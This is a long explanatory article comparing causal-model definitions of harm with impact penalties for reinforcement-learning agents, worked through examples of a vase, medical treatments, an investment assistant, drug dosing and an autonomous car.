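# Causal definitions of harm and side-effect penalties for reinforcement-learning agents, compared

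## Two ways to tell an agent not to make things worse

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by giving it a numerical reward for its actions, which it learns to increase. The agent can do exactly what it is rewarded for and still cause damage, because the reward usually measures one task and little else. Two groups of researchers have proposed remedies, largely without reference to each other.

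The first group takes its idea of harm from moral philosophy and defines it with causal models. It penalizes the agent when a person ends up worse off than she would have been under some alternative action. The second group penalizes the agent according to an impact measure, a number that represents how much the agent has changed the world, or what is still possible in it, relative to a baseline. The baseline is a state or course of events used for comparison. The measure is meant to capture side effects, the changes an agent causes that its task did not require and its reward does not cover.

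### What a reward leaves out

The usual mathematical description of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (descriptions of the environment at one moment), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At time step t, the agent observes the state sₜ, chooses an action aₜ according to its policy, and receives the reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The environment then moves to sₜ₊₁. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Impact researchers usually add a no-op, an action in which the agent does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

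The agent maximises the expected discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. The value of a state, V(s), is the sum the agent can expect from that state onward under its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the sum it can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. Once the agent has good estimates of Q for the best policy, it can choose well simply by taking the action with the highest estimate.

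In the standard example, a robot has to get from A to B quickly, and the shortest route goes through a vase. Suppose arrival earns 1, everything else earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The short path takes four steps and the detour takes six, so arrival is worth 0.9⁴ (about 0.66) by the short path and 0.9⁶ (about 0.53) by the detour. A correctly trained robot breaks the vase, because the short path is worth more and the reward does not depend on the vase.

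*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar case, in which a robot moves a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The designer can penalize broken vases, but no designer will think of everything else the robot might damage, such as electrical sockets it might short or walls it might scrape. The paper argues that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about the rest, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. *Social Impact*, a textbook section on artint.info, describes a delivery robot that should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid running over ants outdoors, so a list of forbidden effects would also need exceptions.

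Amodei and colleagues give two reasons to expect a general remedy for side effects. First, many side effects, such as knocking over furniture, are bad whatever the task is, so a solution for one robot might work for another. Second, the present state of the world tends to reflect what people want, so a random disturbance is more likely to make it worse than better. Research on impact penalties relies heavily on the second reason. The case for penalising change as such is much weaker where people dislike the status quo or where the agent's job is to change it.

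### Interventions and counterfactuals

Researchers who study harm describe the agent's world with a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable's value from its causes and random background factors. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm using such models.

Two variables are enough to show how one works. Let X be the robot's route, either the short path or a detour, and Y the state of the vase afterwards. An unobserved background factor E takes the values 1 to 5 with equal probability and does not influence the route. The equation for Y gives the state of the vase for every combination of X and E. Here are two candidate equations.

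| E | Model A, short path | Model A, detour | Model B, short path | Model B, detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | breaks | breaks | breaks | intact |
| 2 | breaks | intact | breaks | intact |
| 3 | breaks | intact | breaks | intact |
| 4 | intact | intact | intact | breaks |
| 5 | intact | intact | intact | intact |

The first row of Model A might describe a loose shelf that falls on the vase whatever the robot does. The fourth row of Model B might describe a cat that is asleep on the detour and bolts into the vase when the robot comes by.

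An intervention, such as do(X = short path), sets a variable by force and leaves the other equations unchanged. We use it to work out what happens if we act. In both models, the vase breaks with probability 3/5 if the robot takes the short path and 1/5 if it takes the detour. Running the robot thousands of times, with the route assigned by coin toss, would produce these two frequencies under either model, so we could not tell the models apart this way.

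A counterfactual concerns one case that has already happened. The robot took the short path and the vase broke. Would the vase have survived if the robot had gone round? *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) calculates the answer in three steps. The first is to infer the background factors from what happened. A break on the short path means that E was 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. The second is to replay the case with the same factors and the other action, and the third is to read off the outcome. The vase survives the replay in two of the three cases in Model A and in all three in Model B. So the robot's route probably made the difference if Model A is right and certainly did if Model B is right, but the frequencies can't show which model is right. Richens and colleagues point out that, in general, such a calculation involves outcomes under two incompatible actions, which nobody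 can observe together.

The gap matters both before and after the agent acts. In both models, the short path raises the chance of breakage by 2/5 on average. The chance that it breaks a vase the detour would have spared is 2/5 in Model A but 3/5 in Model B, where it also has a 1/5 chance of saving a vase the detour would have broken. The average subtracts the saved vases from the broken ones, but a definition of harm that counts losses and ignores gains does not.

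A Markov decision process can be written in the same form. Vaskov and colleagues write the next state as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ), where ξₜ is the random background factor at step t, and note that such a rewriting always exists. It need not be unique, as the two vase models show. A deterministic environment has no randomness to hold fixed, so the intervention and the counterfactual give the same answer. Krakovna and colleagues can therefore call the state that would have followed from inaction "counterfactual" in a small deterministic test world without deciding what happens to the noise, a decision that a random environment would require.

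### The template both traditions share

Different as their vocabularies are, both groups change the agent's objective in nearly the same way:

total reward = task reward − λ × shortfall against a reference point

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most impact measures as the designer's reward minus λ times the deviation from a baseline. Richens and colleagues start with a person's utility, a number for how well off she is, and subtract λ times the harm. Some authors write β instead of λ for the penalty weight.

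The vase example shows how the weight λ changes the agent's choice. Suppose a broken vase counts as a shortfall of 1, penalized when the vase breaks two steps from now. The short path is then worth about 0.66 − 0.81λ, and the detour is worth more once λ exceeds roughly 0.15. Krakovna and colleagues pair the vase with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Suppose the broken eggs also count as a shortfall of 1 two steps from now, and the omelette gives a reward of 1 two steps after that. Cooking is then better than doing nothing as long as λ stays below 0.81. With any weight between 0.15 and 0.81, the agent avoids breaking the vase but still makes the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a prohibition because a strict rule against irreversible acts would forbid the omelette however large its reward.

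Any proposal of this kind has five parts: the reference point, the comparison, the causal attribution, the required knowledge and the weight.

The reference point is what the actual course of events is compared with. Impact researchers use a baseline, such as the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Richens and colleagues use a default action, such as giving a patient a placebo. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, who published a rival causal definition of harm in 2022, use a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome may count as harm.

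The comparison expresses the gap as a number. Impact researchers call the rule for calculating it a deviation measure. This rule need not involve anyone's welfare and may instead count the states that have become harder to reach. Some impact measures penalize gains in ability as well as losses, so "shortfall" is a slightly loose word for the gap. Harm researchers, by contrast, compare how well off a person is.

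Causal attribution separates the agent's contribution from everything else that happened. A robot judged against the starting state is penalized for every change in the room, including changes people make. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing excludes changes that would have happened anyway. This comparison still handles some cases awkwardly. If a thief robs a man a moment before a second thief would have, the victim is no worse off than if the first thief had done nothing, yet most people would say that she harmed him.

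The harm definitions require a causal model and the utility of the person affected. Impact measures require a way to predict what follows from acting and from not acting, and they are appealing because they don't require a description of what people value. The two approaches also interpret the first term of the template, the task reward, differently. Richens and colleagues, in the basic case, take it to be the user's own utility, while impact researchers take it to be the designer's attempt at a reward and add a penalty because that attempt probably left something out.

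*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applies the same template to harm. It subtracts from the outcome a weight times the harm rate, the share of people who do worse under the chosen action than under a reference action. In its hypothetical medical example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two successive times, with medication as the reference. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but on average it leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication totals 29 and lowers the average harm rate to a quarter. Ignoring discounting, the second plan's outcome is 0.25 lower per patient and its harm rate, summed over the two times, is 0.5 lower, so it scores higher when the weight exceeds 0.5. The example gives no reason to set the weight above or below 0.5.

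A designer can also set a limit instead of a penalty weight. Vaskov and colleagues require the learned policy to cause zero counterfactual harm relative to a safe default policy. Their training method adjusts the weight λ automatically as long as violations persist, so the template still applies, but the designer does not pick λ by hand.

### Where the two traditions came from

Concern with side effects is older than 2016, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* framed the problem in the way later researchers adopted. Amodei and colleagues began with the crudest proposal, which was to penalize the agent for any difference between the present state and the initial one. They rejected it because the agent would also try to prevent changes it hadn't caused, including natural events and the actions of other agents. This failure is now called interference. They then suggested comparing the present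 state with what would have happened under a passive policy, such as the robot standing still, but noted that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not really passive. They also warned that the penalty might depend on how the state is described, since a spinning fan can be described as either constant or constantly changing.

Researchers filled in this sketch over the next few years. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the world with one in which nobody had ever switched the agent on. Jan Leike and colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. One of them, modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban, tests whether an agent has irreversible side effects on its way to a goal. Krakovna and colleagues separated the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure and introduced relative reachability, which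 averages how much harder states are to reach than they would be from the baseline. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) generalised relative reachability to attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary rewards. They wanted to limit side effects because designers often correct a bad reward only after seeing its results, when the agent may already have wrecked the equipment.

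The harm tradition starts in moral philosophy with the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off without it. Joel Feinberg defended a version in the 1980s. Richens and colleagues, who call the account the most widely accepted one, turned it into a formula in 2022, partly to deal with cases such as the two thieves. They recognised these cases as puzzles that theorists of causation had long studied under the heading of actual cause. In the same year, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern based their definition of harm on actual cause itself.

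Philosophers still disagree about the underlying idea. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh grants that such accounts are dominant but argues that they get most ordinary cases wrong, because it is usually neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off. A structural causal model always returns a probability that the victim would have been better off. But if Wingårdh is right, that definite answer comes from the modeller's equations, and two modellers with the same data can disagree, as Models A and B do.

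The two literatures rarely cite each other. Richens and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but neither relative reachability nor AUP, even though Richens and Krakovna both worked at DeepMind. Later papers have mostly cited earlier work in their own line. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) takes its baseline from Krakovna and Turner, while *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes its notion of harm from Richens, Beckers and the philosophers. Vaskov and colleagues come closest to connecting the two lines, since they put counterfactual harm inside a reinforcement learner, but they compare only the two definitions of harm from 2022. Li and colleagues cite Vaskov's work and arrive at outcome minus weighted harm without citing Krakovna, Turner or Richens. A published comparison of the two families is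 hard to find, if one exists.

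## Harm as a loss compared with a default action

According to the counterfactual comparative account, the size of a harm is the gap between how well off a person is and how well off she would otherwise have been. Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, describes a boy who falls from a cliff towards certain death. On the way down, his hand touches a live wire that an electric company negligently left uninsulated, and the shock kills him instantly. In Feinberg's view, the company harmed the boy, but the harm is far less grave because he was worse off for only about a second. In a similar case in 1932, an American court held that the victim had lost too little life to deserve compensation.

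To calculate the loss, we have to choose an alternative for comparison and work out what would have happened under it. The usual wording, "if the event had not occurred", specifies neither the alternative nor its outcome, and several standard objections to the account rely on this.

### Which alternative to compare with

Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, counts five serious objections to the account. One is that it blurs the difference between harming someone and merely failing to benefit her. He replies in part that the comparison depends on context, as statements about what would have happened generally do. The philosopher Ben Bradley, by contrast, thinks ethicists should drop the concept of harm altogether.

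*A Simple Analysis of Harm*, by Johansson and Risberg, describes three cases that are difficult for the account. In the first, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he hadn't sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. Batman would then have been worse off, so the account implies that the Joker did not harm him. In the second, Batman owns two sets of golf clubs and gives Robin the slightly worse set, which is still very good. Otherwise he would have given Robin the better set, so the account implies that the gift harmed Robin. In the third, Robin is in pain, and an all-knowing being therefore believes that he is. If the being had lacked this belief, it would have been because Robin felt no pain, so the account implies that the belief harms Robin.

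Richens and colleagues handle these cases with two changes to the account. They compare the action with a default action that the modeller chooses, and they calculate the alternative by intervening in a structural causal model. The tear gas harms Batman if the Joker's default is to leave him alone, and Batman's gift benefits Robin if Batman's default is to keep both sets of clubs. In the case of the all-knowing being, an intervention that removes the belief leaves the causes of Robin's pain unchanged, so Robin hurts just as much and the belief does not harm him.

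The case of the two thieves remains a problem. If the first thief takes the default action and leaves the victim alone, the second robs him anyway, so the first thief's robbery causes no loss compared with the default. To count it as harm, Richens and colleagues need a variant called path-specific harm, which considers only some of an action's effects.

Naming a default has a philosophical drawback, because it makes every statement about harm relative. The philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts this. According to Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm*, Norcross holds that an act can be worse for someone than one alternative and better than another, but is never simply harmful. Eggleston defends the standard account against him. Richens and colleagues take a position close to Norcross's. They argue that "was the treatment harmful?" is ambiguous in the same way as "was the treatment effective?",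 because both answers depend on what the treatment is compared with.

### The definition

Suppose an agent takes action a in context x, and the outcome is y. The context contains whatever the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history. Let ā be the default action and U the utility of the person affected, whom Richens and colleagues call the user. The counterfactual harm is then

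h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced. For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum.

P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given what actually happened. We compute it with the three-step replay described earlier, using the default as the alternative action. If a patient dies after treatment, for example, she is more likely to have had whatever condition makes the treatment fail.

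The other factor, max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}, is the utility the person lost by not getting the default. If she would have been worse off under the default, the difference is negative and the maximum replaces it with zero. We do this for each possible y* before averaging, so a chance that the action helped her does not cancel a chance that it hurt her.

Reversing the subtraction gives the corresponding formula for benefit. Both formulas apply after the event. To find the expected harm of an action before taking it, we average h over the action's possible outcomes.

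The default action always has zero harm, because it is compared with an exact replay of the same case. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern objected that, when the default is a standard treatment, this counts the treatment as harmless even when it injures the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that no action is harmful compared with itself, and that anyone who wants to know whether the standard treatment is harmful can compare it with no treatment.

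### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The main example in Richens and colleagues is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

Three independent factors determine what happens to each patient. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they recover without treatment. Treatment 1 does nothing for the 40% who are resistant to it, so a patient given treatment 1 dies only if she is both resistant and not robust, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Treatment 2 kills only the 20% who are allergic to it. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 80%, and counting survivors in a trial would show no difference between them.

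Let U be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if she dies, and let the default be no treatment. The expected harm of treatment is then the probability that it kills a patient who would have survived without it. The table below groups 100 patients by whether they live or die with treatment and without it.

| Of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50 | 40 |
| Survive only if treated | 30 | 40 |
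| Die either way | 20 | 10 |
| Survive only if untreated | 0 | 10 |

Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0. Of the 20 patients who die after treatment 2, half are robust and would have recovered on their own. The expected harm to a patient who dies after treatment 2 is therefore 0.5, and the expected harm of the treatment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

The value 0.1 depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. If every allergic patient were also robust, treatment 2 would kill 20 patients per hundred who would otherwise have lived, and if no allergic patient were robust, it would kill no such patients. The survival rates would be 50% without treatment and 80% with it in both cases, so these rates are consistent with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2.

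### Weighing harm against benefit

The table also gives the expected benefit, which is the share of patients who survive only if treated: 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Subtracting the expected harm leaves 0.3 for each, which is exactly how much each treatment raises the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

expected utility of a − expected utility of ā = expected benefit of a − expected harm of a.

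The proof uses the fact that any number equals its positive part minus its negative part. Benefit is the average of the positive part of the difference in utility, and harm is the average of the negative part, so the average difference equals benefit minus harm.

It follows that an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm. It will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To make the agent care more about harm, Richens and colleagues replace utility with the harm-penalised utility,

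V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y).

Since utility already includes each loss once, the total weight on harm is 1 + λ, and the agent accepts an extra unit of harm only for at least 1 + λ units of extra benefit. At λ = 0 it just maximises expected utility, and a negative λ would make it seek harm.

Treatment 1 scores 0.8 for every λ and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is positive. Leaving patients untreated scores 0.5. If treatment 1 is unavailable and λ exceeds 3, the agent therefore treats no one, and 30 more patients in every hundred die than if it had used treatment 2. Some people would defend that choice on the ground that a doctor must not kill, while others would find it monstrous, and the definition leaves the decision to whoever sets λ.

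### Why an objective needs more than outcomes

A designer might try to get the same behaviour without counterfactuals by keeping the survival data and penalising a death after treatment 2 more heavily than a death after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues call any such rule a factual objective. It gives each combination of action, context and actual outcome a score J(a, x, y), and the agent maximises the expected score. Ordinary reinforcement-learning rewards and reward models trained on human feedback both have this form.

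Richens and colleagues use a weak standard to compare factual objectives with harm-penalised utility. An action is strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and strictly less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available, but not when the only alternative is leaving patients untreated, because that saves fewer people. An objective is strictly harmful if maximising it can lead the agent to choose a strictly harmful action.

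Harm-penalised utility passes this test in every environment, for every λ above zero. If an action is strictly harmful, some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. That other action scores higher, so an agent maximising harm-penalised utility never selects the strictly harmful one.

Factual objectives fail the test after some change in the environment. The designer who penalises deaths after treatment 2 more heavily has an objective that favours treatment 1. If the treatments swap mechanisms, so that treatment 1 kills allergic patients and treatment 2 only fails to help resistant ones, the survival rates stay at 50%, 80% and 80%. The objective still favours treatment 1, which out of every hundred patients now kills ten who would have lived. Retraining the agent does not help, because the new data look the same as the old. An objective that favoured treatment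 2 would have caused the same harm before the swap.

The general theorem requires the user's utility to be outcome dependent, meaning that for any two actions considered, the best outcome of either action is better for her than the worst outcome of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than recover untreated violates this condition. If the condition holds for the default action and one other, then maximising the user's utility is strictly harmful after some change in how outcomes arise. If it holds for the default and two others, then maximising any factual objective is strictly harmful after some such change.

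The proof generalises the swap. Richens and colleagues give each action two possible outcomes, its best and its worst, and set the probabilities so that all three actions have equal expected utility. They then change how the outcomes of one action line up with those of the default. In the table, for example, ten of the patients who survive with or without treatment 2 could become patients who survive only if untreated, while the ten who die either way become patients who survive only if treated. Eighty patients would still survive with treatment and fifty without it, but the expected harm would double to 0.2. The opposite change reduces the expected harm to 0 and reproduces the column for treatment 1.

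Richens and colleagues construct one environment in which action a₁ is more harmful than action a₂ and another in which it is less harmful, with every outcome frequency the same in both. A safe objective would have to score a₂ higher in the first environment and a₁ higher in the second. A factual objective depends only on the frequencies, so it gives each action the same score in both environments and is therefore unsafe in at least one. If a₁ and a₂ initially differ in harm, Richens and colleagues first mix the more harmful one with the default action until the two are equally harmful.

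In this argument, the agent chooses between two options other than the default, and the theorem needs that restriction. The default always has zero harm, so it can never be strictly harmful, and an objective that rewards only the default passes the test everywhere. In the medical example, such an objective would leave all patients untreated. The theorem is therefore a problem for objectives meant to accomplish a task.

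The theorem's practical importance is hard to judge, because it shows that a damaging change exists for each factual objective but does not estimate how often such changes occur. It also gives the harm-averse agent an advantage in information. When the treatments swap mechanisms, no survival statistic changes, so an agent that maximises harm-penalised utility with its old causal model also keeps giving treatment 1. It switches only if someone supplies the new model, perhaps after discovering the allergy in a laboratory. The theorem establishes that outcome frequencies cannot reveal harm, whatever the objective, so an agent that avoids harm reliably must get its causal knowledge from another source.

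### An investment and a drug dose

Richens and colleagues use an investment example to show how caution about harm differs from caution about risk. Alice has invested $80 in the stock market, and her return is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor K from 0 to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

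An assistant that maximises the expected return chooses K = 20, for an expected $2,000. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant maximises the expected return minus λ times its variance. It never makes the clever trade, although the trade leaves Alice $10 richer whatever the market does. For low λ it prefers to multiply the investment, by a factor that falls as λ rises. The factor reaches 1.6 when λ is about 0.0031, and from there on the assistant prefers to cancel. The trade does not reduce the variance of Alice's own investment, and the assistant penalises that variance as if it were responsible for it.

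A harm-averse assistant subtracts λ times the expected harm instead. The trade causes no harm, since Alice always ends up with more than she would have had. Multiplying the investment by K harms her only when the investment loses money, and the harm is then K − 1 times her original loss. Her average original loss, with gains counted as zero, is about $8.33, so the expected harm at K = 20 is about $158. The assistant makes the trade when λ exceeds about 11.9. It never cancels the investment, because cancelling has a lower expected return than the trade and causes some harm.

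The example shows that a penalty on harm does not make the assistant interfere with Alice's own risks, but it is weaker evidence that harm aversion makes an agent cautious. Even with λ at 10, which sounds like a strong aversion to harm, the assistant multiplies her investment by 20, giving her about a one-in-six chance of losing money on that scale. The expected gain is so large that a penalty on average harm has little effect.

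The other application uses clinical data. Richens and colleagues take a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to the results of randomised trials. It predicts the improvement in a patient's symptoms, in points on a standard psychiatric scale, as

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε,

where a is the daily dose in milligrams, f is a smooth curve that lets the effect level off and then decline, and ε is random noise. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ are also random, so the same dose has different effects in different cases. The improvement serves as the utility and a dose of zero as the default.

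In this model, harm means that a patient does worse than she would have done without the drug. Let Δ be the average improvement over a zero dose and s its standard deviation. The expected harm is then

s·φ(Δ/s) − Δ·Φ(−Δ/s),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. The noise ε drops out, because the replay holds it fixed and it affects both sides of the comparison equally.

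The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. At λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues report that a dose below the usual optimum can cut the expected harm by 50% while reducing the average effect by 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%. They conclude that ignoring harm will often lead to extreme amounts of it.

The absolute numbers look less dramatic. Putting the published parameters into the formula gives these values:

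| Daily dose | Average improvement (points) | Expected harm (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 0.0052 |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 | 0.0012 |
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 | 0.0005 |

The 90% reduction is thus from about 0.005 points of harm to 0.0005. To get it, patients give up about 0.2 points of average improvement, or roughly 44 points for each point of harm avoided. Richens and colleagues defend large weights on the ground that medicine demands a high ratio of benefit to harm, but even without the penalty, at 19.3 mg, the drug provides about 2,000 points of expected benefit per point of expected harm. The model also leaves out the drug's physical side effects, which for many patients would be the main reason to prefer a lower dose. The calculation shows that the method works on a continuous range of doses, but it gives little reason to think that doctors who ignore this kind of harm are prescribing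 badly.

### What the definition assumes

Richens and colleagues assume that the structural causal model is known. They concede that this is unlikely in complex domains and suggest using an upper bound on the harm where the model is uncertain. Simulators are an exception, because a programmer can observe the counterfactual directly by rerunning a simulation with the same random factors and a different action.

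They also assume that there is no hidden confounding, meaning that no unmeasured factor influences both the action and the outcome. This assumption often fails for hospital records. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients and the records don't show how sick those patients were, the drug will look worse than it is. A model fitted to the records will then give wrong estimates of both what the drug did and what would have happened without it.

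The basic definition covers a single decision. An agent that acts repeatedly needs a default action for each step, and Richens and colleagues sketch this extension for reinforcement learning but don't test it. They add that a harm-averse agent can still do damage if its causal model is wrong or it explores unsafely.

Finally, the definition covers only one person, whose utility the modeller knows. With several people, someone has to decide whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Suppose an action gives Ann one unit of utility and takes one from Ben. If we calculate harm for each person separately and add the results, the harm is 1. If we add their utilities first and then apply the formula, the harm is 0. The second method omits Ben's loss, whereas the formula applied to a single patient counts a possible loss even if the patient might gain instead.

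## Harm as causing an outcome below a default level

Under the basic formula for counterfactual harm, the case of the two thieves involves no harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) attribute this to how the formula treats causation. The first thief caused the loss even though it would have happened without her, and theorists of causation already have definitions that give this result. Beckers and his co-authors therefore ask whether an event caused the outcome, in a precise sense of "cause", and whether the outcome left the person below a default utility, a level of well-being that the modeller chooses to suit the situation.

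### What counts as a cause

The simplest test for a cause is the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In Richens and colleagues' version of the robbery, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would otherwise have robbed him a moment later. Let A = 1 if Alice robs Bob, E = 1 if Eve does, and B = 1 if Bob keeps his clubs. Eve robs him exactly when Alice does not, so E = 1 − A, and Bob keeps his clubs only if A and E are both 0. In fact A = 1, E = 0 and B = 0. If we intervene to set A to 0, E becomes 1 and B is still 0, so Alice's robbery fails the but-for test.

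Halpern's definition of an actual cause lets us repeat the test while holding other facts at their actual values. Eve did not rob Bob, so we may hold E at 0. If A and E are both 0, Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice's robbery caused his loss.

Beckers and colleagues put the definition in a contrastive form, which names an alternative to the cause and an alternative to the outcome. Take a causal model and fix all the background factors. Then X = x rather than x′ is an actual cause of O = o rather than o′ if three conditions hold:

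- **AC1.** X = x and O = o both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables W, possibly empty, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values gives the outcome o′, which differs from o.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 matters only when the candidate cause has several parts. It stops "Alice robbed Bob and wore a red scarf" from counting as a cause, because the robbery is enough on its own.

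The result depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a heart attack kills Batman an instant before a flaming cannonball hits his body, and the model has variables only for the heart attack, the cannonball's arrival and his death. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball hit him, he dies with or without the heart attack. Beckers and colleagues add a variable for whether the cannonball killed him. Because he was already dead, the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. They see the same structure in the case of a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it.

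### From cause to harm

To define harm, we also need an outcome variable O, a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 for the person affected, and the default utility d. The event X = x harms her if two conditions hold:

- **H1.** u(o) < d.
- **H2.** For some alternative x′ and outcome o′, X = x rather than x′ caused O = o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

H2 closely follows an account by the philosopher Thomas Bontly, who did not use a default. Without H1, anyone who kept a present for herself would count as harming the person she might have given it to. Without H2, a successful operation that gives a dying patient temporary relief would count as harming her, because it leaves her below the default of good health even though nothing better was possible.

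The default varies with the situation, and people can disagree about it. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where the waiter expects none. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as a strength.

A further condition defines what they call strict harm:

- **H3.** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome of setting X to x′ and holding nothing else fixed.

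An event that satisfies H1 and H2 but not H3 did harm, but the alternative would really have turned out worse.

### How much harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, express the amount of harm as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

and take the largest value over every alternative x′ and outcome o′ that pass the causal test. If none pass, the harm is 0. The inner minimum caps the comparison at the default, so nobody suffers harm by missing an outcome better than d.

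In their example, Alice's restaurant bill is $100, and the waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100. A 20% tip is customary, so the default d is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and leaves all of it, the harm is 0, because she could not have given more. If she leaves $1, the harm is min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, a $5 tip causes a harm of 0.15, and any tip of $20 or more causes none, although she would have to leave all $30 to maximise the waiter's utility.

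When the background factors are uncertain, we can average the harm over them. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery cures her (utility 1) with probability 1 − p and kills her (utility 0) with probability p. If she finds anything short of full health unacceptable, the default d is 1. The formula gives medication an expected harm of 0.5(1 − p) and surgery 0.5p, so surgery is less harmful whenever p is below 0.5. (Beckers and colleagues give the two harms as 0.5 and p, which leads to the same choice.) If she has grown used to the medication, d is 0.5, so medication causes no harm and surgery still has an expected harm of 0.5p.

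Beckers and colleagues like this second result because they think one should not gamble when a good enough outcome is certain. But an agent that only minimises harm would then refuse the surgery even if p were one in a million, because a cure, though better than the default, does not offset the risk of harm. Beckers and colleagues also let the modeller replace probabilities with weights, so that a risk people ignore in daily life, such as driving at the speed limit, can count as zero. Someone would have to choose these weights, but they would allow the agent to accept very safe surgery.

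### The car that steers into a fence

An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and, on its current course, would hit it within 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, is entitled to 10 seconds' warning before he has to take over, so the car does not alert him. It steers into the safety fence, which injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely.

Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. The car steered into the fence and so did not hit the stationary car. If we hold fixed that it did not hit the stationary car, but suppose that it had not steered, Bob would have been unhurt. With a default utility of d = 1, steering therefore harmed him by 0.5. It did not strictly harm him, because if we hold nothing fixed, not steering leads to a collision with the stationary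 car and a utility of 0.

Bob replies that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. We can represent his claim by adding a third option, alerting the driver, which leads to a utility of 1. Steering then strictly harms him. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about whether this third option existed, but it does not settle whether Bob has the driving skill he claims.

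H3 matters a good deal if the car uses the formula to decide what to do, though Beckers and colleagues drop it from the quantitative definition on the ground that it rarely matters. Suppose steering and doing nothing are the only options. If the car does nothing, Bob's utility is 0 when steering would have made it 0.5, so the harm of doing nothing is also 0.5. Minimising harm then gives the car no reason to prefer the fence to the collision. If the injury from the fence were slightly worse, with a utility of 0.4, steering would cause a harm of 0.6 and doing nothing only 0.4, so the car would choose the collision.

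This happens because the formula compares steering with a safe outcome that was never available. Beckers and colleagues mention a strict version of the quantity that is 0 whenever H3 fails. Under it, steering causes no harm, so the car steers. Counterfactual harm gives the same answer if the default action is to do nothing. For an agent that has to choose, the strict version looks much safer, whether or not Bob's complaint afterwards is justified.

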